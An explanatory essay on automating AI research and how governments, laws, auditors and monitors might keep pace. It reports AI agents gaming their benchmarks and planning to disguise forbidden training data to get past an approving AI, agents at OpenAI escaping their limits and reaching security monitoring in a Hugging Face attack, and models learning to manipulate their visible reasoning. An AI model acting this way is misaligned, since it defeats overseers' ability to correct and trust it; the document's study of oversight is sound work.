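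People can state the goals of some parts of AI design exactly. When an AI system rewrites a piece of code to run faster, an engineer can ask for a proof that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. She wouldn't have to read the new code, so formal proofs could spare reviewers some of the work that now threatens to overwhelm them. But nobody has a formal definition of an honest model, or of one that would always refuse to help with an attack, so Lean can't be used to prove that a model has these properties.

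People could also lose control of what the machines are trying to prove. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with certain questions in the October collection. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. A badly chosen question in mathematics mostly wastes effort, but the choice of goal in AI design determines what the next system will be like. It is also one of the few decisions that a person could make without being able to follow the rest of the work.

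### Using AI for safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but much of it lacks goals as exact as a theorem. Researchers often use benchmarks instead, which are collections of test cases that measure a particular fault. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper partly from Anthropic, studied what AI can do when benchmarks set the goal. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

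Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each proposed a training method, explained it in a short paper, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Separate software then scored the model, and the agents used the score to choose what to try next. Because they never saw the test questions, they could not train a model to repeat the answers. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on another benchmark the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

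For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could choose the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. It still suggests a workable division of labour, in which people decide what to measure and machines search for methods that a person would not have found.

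One part of the study comes close to nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours this version scored 65 per cent on a test of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the test covered only the ten faults, so the result provides little evidence about much larger gaps in capability or about unknown faults.

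That restriction to known faults is the approach's main weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much of this research involves vague questions whose answers neither people nor AI can reliably judge. Everyone could then miss serious errors, and a company would train the next model in the mistaken belief that it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions. Their benchmarks are somewhat like the theorem statements in Lean, since people can choose a goal and measure success without knowing how to achieve it. But a model can pass every benchmark and still have a fault nobody thought to test for.

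The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, according to an AI monitor and a second review. Most of these were attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Some agents planned to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the AI system that approved their proposals. None of the best methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, where some stated their plans openly, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

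Future systems may reveal less through their written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that reading a model's reasoning was becoming a less useful way to monitor it (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He said this was because models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and because better initial training lets them do more without writing out their thoughts. OpenAI is also looking into monitoring a model's internal activity, but Pachocki said no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, likewise call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

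Pachocki's finding is compatible with the encouraging one but makes it less secure. If nobody could have read the agents' reasoning, their methods would still have passed the hidden benchmark, but it would have been harder to tell an honest success from a clever shortcut, and the low rate of detected cheating would have been weaker evidence that cheating was rare. OpenAI has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful, but admitting that it is losing a safety tool is less flattering than most of what AI companies say about themselves.

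### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that people must match a system's intelligence to control it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to affect the world, and argue that safety depends on limiting power. People can audit a system, monitor it, install fail-safes and give it only the access its task requires. Engineers and security specialists already use such methods on systems that no single person fully understands. People can also use AI tools, so comparing a machine with an unaided human brain is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

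The argument is strongest where people can limit the harm a system does without judging the quality of its work. A bank can cap the amount a trader may risk even if nobody at the bank trades as well. But the limits have to hold against a system that may look for ways around them. OpenAI's agents got past their limits in the Hugging Face incident, and the company has since isolated its agents more strictly and further restricted their internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to learn in this way, but their optimism depends partly on AI advancing and spreading slowly enough to leave time for such repairs.

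AI design poses a more specific problem, because an AI system's work can affect later models that aren't under the same restrictions. A company can keep the system off the internet and still not know whether the training method it proposes is sound. If the method has a hidden flaw, the company will build the flaw into the next model, which may have much more access. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors in this way.

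Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company should restrict the next model too. It could also refuse any training method that its engineers can neither explain nor test adequately, and keep using the last method they understood. People could take both steps without being as intelligent as the machine, but they would have to give up some of what it could do, which a company would find hard if its competitors did not do the same.

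## Why do laws lag behind AI, and can institutions be made faster?

A law could make every company hold back at the same time, so that none lost business by being careful. But legislators need time to find out what is happening, agree on a response and bring it into force, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) attributes this to politicians and officials moving more slowly than industrial laboratories. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which any such law would affect.

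### Collingridge's dilemma

The lag matters because people often can't put things right once the law catches up. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had built towns around cars by the time they understood the worse problems.

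Suppose that evidence of harm takes e months to gather, that a law then takes L months to pass and enforce, and that the technology is too entrenched to change after T months. A legislature that waits for evidence acts in time only if

e + L < T.

Faster AI research reduces T, because companies come to depend on new systems sooner. It may not reduce e as much, since some harms appear only after people have used a system for a while, and it does not by itself reduce L. Legislators can lower e by measuring AI better, lower L by preparing powers in advance, and raise T by keeping systems easy to withdraw. Collingridge favoured decisions whose mistakes people could discover and correct easily. By that standard, releasing a model's parameters to the public is a poor decision to make early, because nobody can recall them.

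### Why AI is harder to legislate for than most technologies

AI companies hold much of the evidence legislators need. Developers use their most capable systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that research could therefore become heavily automated before anyone outside noticed. Laws that require companies to report on their models mostly omit this automation or do not specify what to measure. Legislators also have difficulty finding expert advice outside the companies. Hadfield and Freedman observe in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the people who understand AI best are mostly those who build and sell it.

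Technical thresholds written into law also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, as in the estimate Chan and colleagues use, then after 40 months a developer could train an equally capable model with about 2 × 10^22 calculations, almost 500 times fewer. An unchanged threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

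The hardest problem is keeping institutions in balance. Chan and colleagues argue that companies, states and branches of government can check each other only while none of them can vastly out-think the others. Courts, for example, rely on each side to find the weaknesses in the other's case. If a company's AI systems could produce a hundred plausible legal arguments for every one that an agency's lawyers had time to answer, the agency could lose cases it ought to win. Passing laws faster would not solve this, because the agency would be just as outmatched when enforcing the new laws.

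### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal focused on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026.

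The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI in products with their own safety rules to August 2028. The central part of the original proposal will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission published it.

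METR's measure of task length offers one way to compare this with the pace of AI. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a process lasting L months. At the four-month rate, a 40-month process spans ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when a government proposed a law, they would be doing tasks of about six months' full-time work by the time it came into force.

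| Procedure | Time | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to most high-risk duties | 80 months | 1,000,000 times | 2,800 times |
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months | 1,000 times | 52 times |
| Yearly revision of a rule | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Rule change by an agency | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
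| Emergency order | 1 week | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |

The seven-month column better matches the period when the EU was legislating, because METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whether the faster rate will last for years is uncertain.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of what the law must handle. A model that succeeds half the time at a month-long task may still be too unreliable for a company to use unsupervised, and the tests use well-specified tasks, mostly in software. Risk also doesn't grow in proportion to task length. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies equally to software that works for a minute or a month. Rules that assume a particular way of working are more likely to become outdated. For example, a duty to test each model before release misses most of the risk if the company uses the model internally for months beforehand.

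The measure can also understate the change because it describes only what one system can do. Some 1,200 agents took part in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, and their number and coordination mattered at least as much as the length of task each could complete. The thousandfold figure is best understood as a warning to legislators that the AI they regulate may be very different from the systems they studied.

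### Powers prepared in advance

Because the growth is exponential, halving a 40-month process reduces the growth during it from about a thousandfold to 32-fold. Doing the slow work before it is needed saves the most time. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. The legislature would decide beforehand who may act, on what evidence, for how long, and how a company can appeal. In an emergency, an official would only have to establish that the conditions had been met.

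Delegated rule-making divides the work in a similar way. The legislature sets the aim and lets an agency change the details. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, delegates less power. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), it directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

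The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, it would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent, with limited court review. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safety measures earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If AI research is accelerating, a power limited to imminent catastrophes may come too late. The bill also illustrates the pacing problem. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it came out of a package of AI legislation so broad that it could have gone to as many as eight committees, and that its co-sponsor Jay Obernolte called the process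 "frustratingly slow". In September he was hoping for a hearing in November.

Powers that officials can use quickly are also easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. Court appeals reduce this danger but take time, so the legislature might let an order take effect at once but lapse after a few weeks unless a judge confirms it.

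Governments can write emergency plans and run war games without new powers. Chan and colleagues want them to plan for several scenarios, including a loss of control over AI and a sudden disruption of the labour market, and to simulate an intelligence explosion. In a war game, officials play governments and companies and respond to events as an organiser reveals them. This can show that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody knows whom to call at a company. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders with authority at OpenAI did not know what another team had seen weeks earlier. An exercise might expose this sort of failure, but only if the organisers think of a scenario in which information doesn't reach the people who need it. Nobody has yet shown how well such exercises prepare governments for AI.

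### AI tools in government

Governments could use AI to speed up their work, as Chan and colleagues also recommend. An agency might use it to summarise thousands of public comments, compare a draft with existing law, or look for loopholes that a company could exploit. This would also reduce the imbalance between the agency and companies that use AI against it in court.

The time saved depends on how much of the process is such work. Suppose research, drafting and analysing comments take up half of a 40-month process, and AI makes them instant. The remaining 20 months of consultation, negotiation and voting would still span five doublings. Some of that time could be cut, but much of it has a purpose. A trade union needs time to ask its members about a bill, and governments that disagree about it need time to find a compromise they can defend at home. A legislature that removed these stages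 would be faster partly because fewer people could influence it.

Officials might also rely on advice they cannot check. They may well be using a model made by a company they regulate, and even an honest model can have blind spots about its own risks. Chan and colleagues worry that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. An AI system might carry out an unlawful order that a civil servant could refuse. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, publishing key information about those systems, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check each other. They would also give citizens and civil society timely access to AI, so that these groups could detect and challenge unlawful uses of it.

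China has made detailed rules quickly with mostly conventional methods. As Hadfield and Clark recount, its interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. A standards body then turned them into numerical tests. A developer must have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark attribute the speed partly to a one-party state's ability to intervene directly in companies, which democracies would not want to copy. They also say the tests' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A model could do well on such a test and still be dangerous in ways that none of the questions address.

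### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments decide what regulation should achieve and leave the methods to private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out the first version of the idea. A government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one and pay for its services. That regulator could inspect the company, set requirements and collect fines. The government would audit the regulators and suspend or revoke the licences of any that did not achieve the required outcomes.

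Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would decide which testing companies qualified, using a general principle such as "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not help people make such weapons. The group could demand better tests as attacks improved, without a change to the law. Testing companies would have a commercial reason to invest in new methods, an incentive that Hadfield and Clark think public agencies lack.

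The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they could not compete by being lenient, because a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. The system works best when the government can count outcomes, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way. If a regulator's clients operated for a combined ten years without a catastrophe, the government could be 95 per cent confident only that each company's risk was below about 26 per cent a year, so it could not tell a good regulator from a lucky bad one. It would have to judge regulators on tests instead, as Hadfield and Clark's expert group would, so it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

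Companies would also choose and pay the verifiers who oversee them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. But insurers set prices partly from past losses, and frontier AI has had few. They also have less reason to worry about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them, since they wouldn't pay for the damage beyond that point.

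Private regulators would find it difficult to be independent even with good financial rules, because many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A strict cap would leave a regulator with fewer people who understood the work. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, also asks whether AI companies would buy the start-ups meant to regulate them.

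### What California enacted

California has adopted part of this idea. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors more generally. Hadfield and Freedman had promoted the original SB 813 as a version of regulatory markets in which companies that met the standards would get protection from lawsuits, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. A later draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law includes neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits.

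The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose verification organisations. The agency must consider their expertise, methods and independence, and set procedures for suspending them. Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation, but they may pay one to assess them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

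AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that earlier drafts would have started registration two years sooner, in January 2027, and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are auditing it.

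| | Proposal by Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety outcomes | The government sets them | None set for AI systems |
| Who approves the private bodies | The government licenses them | The agency designates verification organisations and registers auditors |
| Use by AI companies | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Powers over AI companies | Can impose requirements and fines | None |
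| Grounds for removal | Failure to achieve the outcomes | Mainly misconduct, conflicts of interest and poor standards |

California has provided for approved verifiers, but they are not regulators, because the state neither sets required outcomes nor requires companies to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first of its kind in the nation. Connecticut had already enacted a pilot in the spring, under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations whose certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

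The California laws may still help by giving the state a pool of vetted auditors that a later law could require companies to use. But the agency has almost 16 months to write its criteria for SB 813, and at the four-month rate, task length would double nearly four times in that period. Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those are right, the state could be choosing its first verifiers only shortly before then, and the auditors' register might open afterwards.

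### Rules that act at machine speed

Stock exchanges already use rules that take effect faster than any official could decide. American exchanges adopted "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Under the present rules, all American exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These stops do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. If the index falls 20 per cent, trading ends for the day.

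The 7 per cent rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 9 March it did so within minutes of the opening. Nobody had to call a meeting or understand why prices were falling, because regulators and exchanges had set the threshold years before. The halts gave people time to check their positions and decide what to do next, though the index kept falling until 23 March.

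The trading-halt rule works partly because the index is public and computers update it continuously. Trades also pass through the exchanges' own systems, so the exchanges can enforce a halt, which then ends automatically. A rule for AI would need similar conditions. It might suspend automated research at a company for a week when some measurement crossed a threshold, but a suitable measurement is hard to find.

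Training compute is the easiest to measure, because a developer can count the calculations. But an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the case that worries Chan and colleagues most, might never cross a compute threshold.

Capability tests measure something closer to what matters, but they are slow and imprecise. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a law required a pause when a company's models improved at twice their earlier pace, METR's estimate of 1.9 times would be uncertain enough for lawyers to argue for months about whether the company had reached the threshold.

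Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads is an example of the first. If reaching 50 per cent triggered a pause, a company could stay below that threshold by recording a person as the leader of projects that AI mostly ran. These indicators are useful for warning officials, but they are too easy to dispute or manipulate to justify an automatic pause in research.

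Security incidents are better suited to triggering automatic rules. There is usually a definite answer to whether an agent has reached the internet without permission or altered its own logs, and software can detect some of these events within seconds. If OpenAI had had a rule that stopped its agents at the first such event until someone investigated, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the rule would not have depended on the right executive hearing about the event. Those agents also got into some of OpenAI's security monitoring, so the system that stopped them would have to run on equipment they could not reach. A company would also have a reason to look less hard for incidents if each one interrupted its research, so someone outside the company would need to look for them too.

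False alarms would be a problem with any trigger. A detector with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each week would wrongly stop research about once a year. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce this to about once in 48 years. But if each detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time, both would detect only 81 per cent of real dangers. A legislature would probably accept more false alarms for a one-day halt than for a six-month one.

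An automatic halt would also miss an acceleration that involved no security incident. Officials would need the slower indicators to notice one. Those indicators could lead to a less drastic step, such as a compulsory outside review within a month, for which a few weeks' delay in measurement would matter less.

### Whether early rules lock in mistakes

The usual objection to preparing rules early follows from the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators who act before they understand a technology may regulate a problem that turns out to be minor, and the rule can then be hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply may defend it because it burdens new competitors, and auditors who earn a living from it will defend it too. Amuse on X imagines an inspection system with only three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for each appointment, which effectively bans whatever needs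 inspection.

Waiting does the same kind of harm, since companies would meanwhile build their research around AI systems that no outsider had reviewed, and would then have strong reasons to resist any change. The objection therefore matters most for rules that legislators cannot easily revise. It is a good argument against writing a compute threshold into a statute, but a weaker one against setting up an agency to measure AI progress or a procedure for emergency orders, because these remain useful even if early expectations about AI prove wrong.

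Expiry dates also protect against mistaken rules, because a rule with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing. Under the proposals that accompany the FRONTIER Act, federal law would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Three years is still nine doublings at the four-month rate, so rules about frontier AI might need much shorter terms. If terms are very short, though, a useful rule could lapse while legislators are busy with something else.

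The EU's postponement shows how long a correction can take when it requires new legislation. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after it was clear that the standards would be late. The delay came into force eight months later, days before the original deadline.

China corrected a mistake much faster in January 2016, after introducing its own stock-market circuit breakers. They stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two levels were so close that investors may have rushed to sell before the market closed. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Because it could do so without waiting for a new law, the badly chosen thresholds lasted only four trading days.

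## How could outsiders see what happens inside AI companies?

China's regulator knew within days that its circuit breakers had failed, because share prices are public. But the figures that would reveal an acceleration in AI research are inside the companies doing it. Outsiders see them only if a company publishes them or lets somebody in to look, either by choice or because a law requires it.

### Models that never reach the public

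Many AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to somebody outside the company. The developer does not have to publish this report for a model that only its own researchers use, even if they have used it for six months to design the next one.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also involved unreleased models.

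In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified three weaknesses in American and European rules. The rules may not make clear whether they cover internal systems at all. Companies assess a model at one moment but keep changing the systems their staff use. Regulators also know much less than the company does about what those systems are doing. For example, a company might test a model in January, when it can only suggest code, and in March let it start training runs by itself. The January test would describe a much less risky arrangement, and a regulator who didn't know about the change would have no reason to ask for a new assessment.

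SB 53 partly covers internal use. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A company that had doubled its pace of research could truthfully report that it had found no such risk, and the state might never learn about the doubling.

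New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market. Its preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers a model that designs the next commercial model.

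| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Internal use | Published plan and regular summaries to the state | Similar to California | Largely outside the rules until the model reaches the market |
| Automated AI research | No duty to report how much AI does | No duty to report how much AI does | The code lists it as a capability to consider when assessing risk |
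| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference in the first days of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A developer can report an incident only after discovering it, so the effectiveness of a reporting law depends on how much the company knows about its own systems.

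### Figures that would reveal automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes more than a dozen measures that companies could track. Some concern the "oversight gap", its term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper separates both quantities from the capacity for oversight, because a company may have enough skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools but not use them, to save time or money.

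Automation could widen this gap by making each decision more consequential. It could also narrow it, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor these systems continuously, which human employees would not accept. Finding out whether oversight is keeping up therefore requires measurement.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount and use of compute | Whether machines are replacing or adding to human labour | Fairly low |
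| Researchers' use of time | Whether people are doing research, checking it or mostly giving instructions | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Which actions no longer need a person's approval | Fairly low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI's influence has spread beyond routine work | Fairly low |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research | Whether the systems are working against their instructions | Moderate |
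| Reviews of past defects | Which errors got through and how long they lasted | High |

The measures are more useful in combination. If AI begins to influence more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its work rises, the company has a reason to worry that neither figure would give by itself. The list of permissions is useful because it records decisions rather than opinions. For example, an auditor can see from it that agents gained permission in March to start large training runs, without relying on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

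The paper also proposes testing whether a company's oversight would catch sabotage. A tester directs an AI system to interfere with experiments, for instance by altering results, and records whether the company's usual monitoring detects it. If the monitoring caught all of 60 independent attempts, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the monitoring would miss fewer than about 5 per cent of similar attempts. The company would know much less about kinds of sabotage the testers had not thought of. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal mainly tests automated monitoring. To find out whether people would notice, the company would have to put the sabotaged work in its reviewers' normal queue without warning them.

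Reviews of past defects examine mistakes the company has already found. Investigators ask whether a person or an AI system approved the work, how serious the mistake was, and how long it took to find. A flaw found after eight months shows how well people reviewed work eight months ago. Undiscovered flaws aren't counted, so a fall in the number of defects could mean better work or worse checking.

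Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals could hide the most important case, a sharp acceleration at a single company. If one of four equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the total would rise by only 25 per cent, which might look like normal growth in a good year.

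Bodkin and colleagues mainly object that none of these measures establishes how much automation is too much. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of the measures but have not committed to specific numerical limits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. That is a good reason not to rely on one number, but a company could still promise to let outsiders investigate when several measures rose together.

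### Auditors who stay

Somebody has to check the figures, and existing audits do little of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors who issue these certificates confirm that management processes exist, not that staff understand their models. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence and access, but that access does not include a company's source code, development process or staff.

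Miles Brundage and others have proposed four "AI assurance levels" for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. Bodkin and colleagues describe the lowest, AAL-1, as limited assurance and the highest, AAL-4, as very high assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors spend at least several months with deep access to the company's systems, safety and security processes and decision-making, and interview staff about how things work in practice. At AAL-4, auditing is continuous and is meant to succeed even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

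The length of an audit affects what the auditors can find. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and examined one week of events. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside the company with continuing access to its models, data and staff. Such an evaluator might have heard about the agents' messages in May, when an internal team first saw them, and could then have asked whether the company's leaders knew.

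Other industries already have government inspectors working on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. They can walk around the site, watch the operators and look at records whenever they choose. Federal examiners also work inside the largest American banks for long periods. Both groups have a legal right to the information they need, and they report to an agency that can order changes.

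Inspectors who are always on site can still miss problems. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase built up positions that lost the bank more than $6 billion while dozens of federal examiners worked there. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports to the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would have to choose what to examine from a much larger and faster flow of work, and could miss problems too.

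Auditors may also become too close to the people they examine. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating them between teams to bring a fresh view. Rotation reduces expertise, because each newcomer has to learn the company's private methods.

METR is financially independent of AI companies but relies on them for access. KSL reports that it lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have let it use their models for free, including for its own research and engineering. More importantly, no law entitles METR to enter a company, so an evaluator who criticises a company too harshly might not be invited back. METR has still repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been harsher with a legal right to return.

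### A comprehension audit from selection to remedy

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would examine the people instead of their product. The staff responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, any work that depends on that research would have to stop.

Suppose three researchers have directed several hundred AI agents to find a better mixture of training data, and the company has approved the result for its next model. The auditors have spent weeks learning the company's systems, and they follow its code changes, experiments and plans for large training runs. They have time to audit only some projects, and they choose this one because it changed a lot of code and drew almost no comments from human reviewers. They would also choose some projects at random, to see trends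 across the company.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the specifications, code, results and records of decisions, and may use AI to navigate this material as long as they understand the work themselves. If the records showed that people had been closely involved, the auditors could drop the case with a short report explaining why, unless they had chosen it at random. Here they find almost nothing about why the agents discarded some of the data, so they ask for a meeting.

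The researchers now first learn about the audit, and the meeting follows too soon for them to make up for what they failed to learn before. If the company misses the deadline, it must pause the work until the meeting takes place.

For perhaps ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the new mixture contains, why the team preferred it and how it could fail. The researchers may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. Together, the researchers explain the design, the code and most of the results, but nobody can explain why the agents removed a large collection of documents about deception. The team had accepted the change because the model's score went up.

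Different people can answer different questions. The auditors would give a conditional pass if there were a gap in a minor part of the work, with a deadline for filling it. But the purpose of this project is to choose data, so a single critical gap is enough for them to fail it.

The researchers can ask for corrections to the draft report or appeal to a review board, but the restrictions remain in force meanwhile. The company may not release or internally use any system that depends on the new mixture, and a senior executive becomes responsible for solving the problem by a set date. The researchers might study the missing documents and find a good reason for removing them, or restore the old mixture. The auditors then hold another meeting about that point, and the restrictions end if the answers are good enough. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release models and has to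 withdraw those already affected.

Bodkin and colleagues don't want a failure to harm anyone's career. This seems sensible, because a researcher who feared for her job would have more reason to bluff.

A company doesn't need to audit everything to discover that understanding is declining. If staff fail to understand a fraction f of their projects, and auditors choose n projects at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

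1 − (1 − f)^n.

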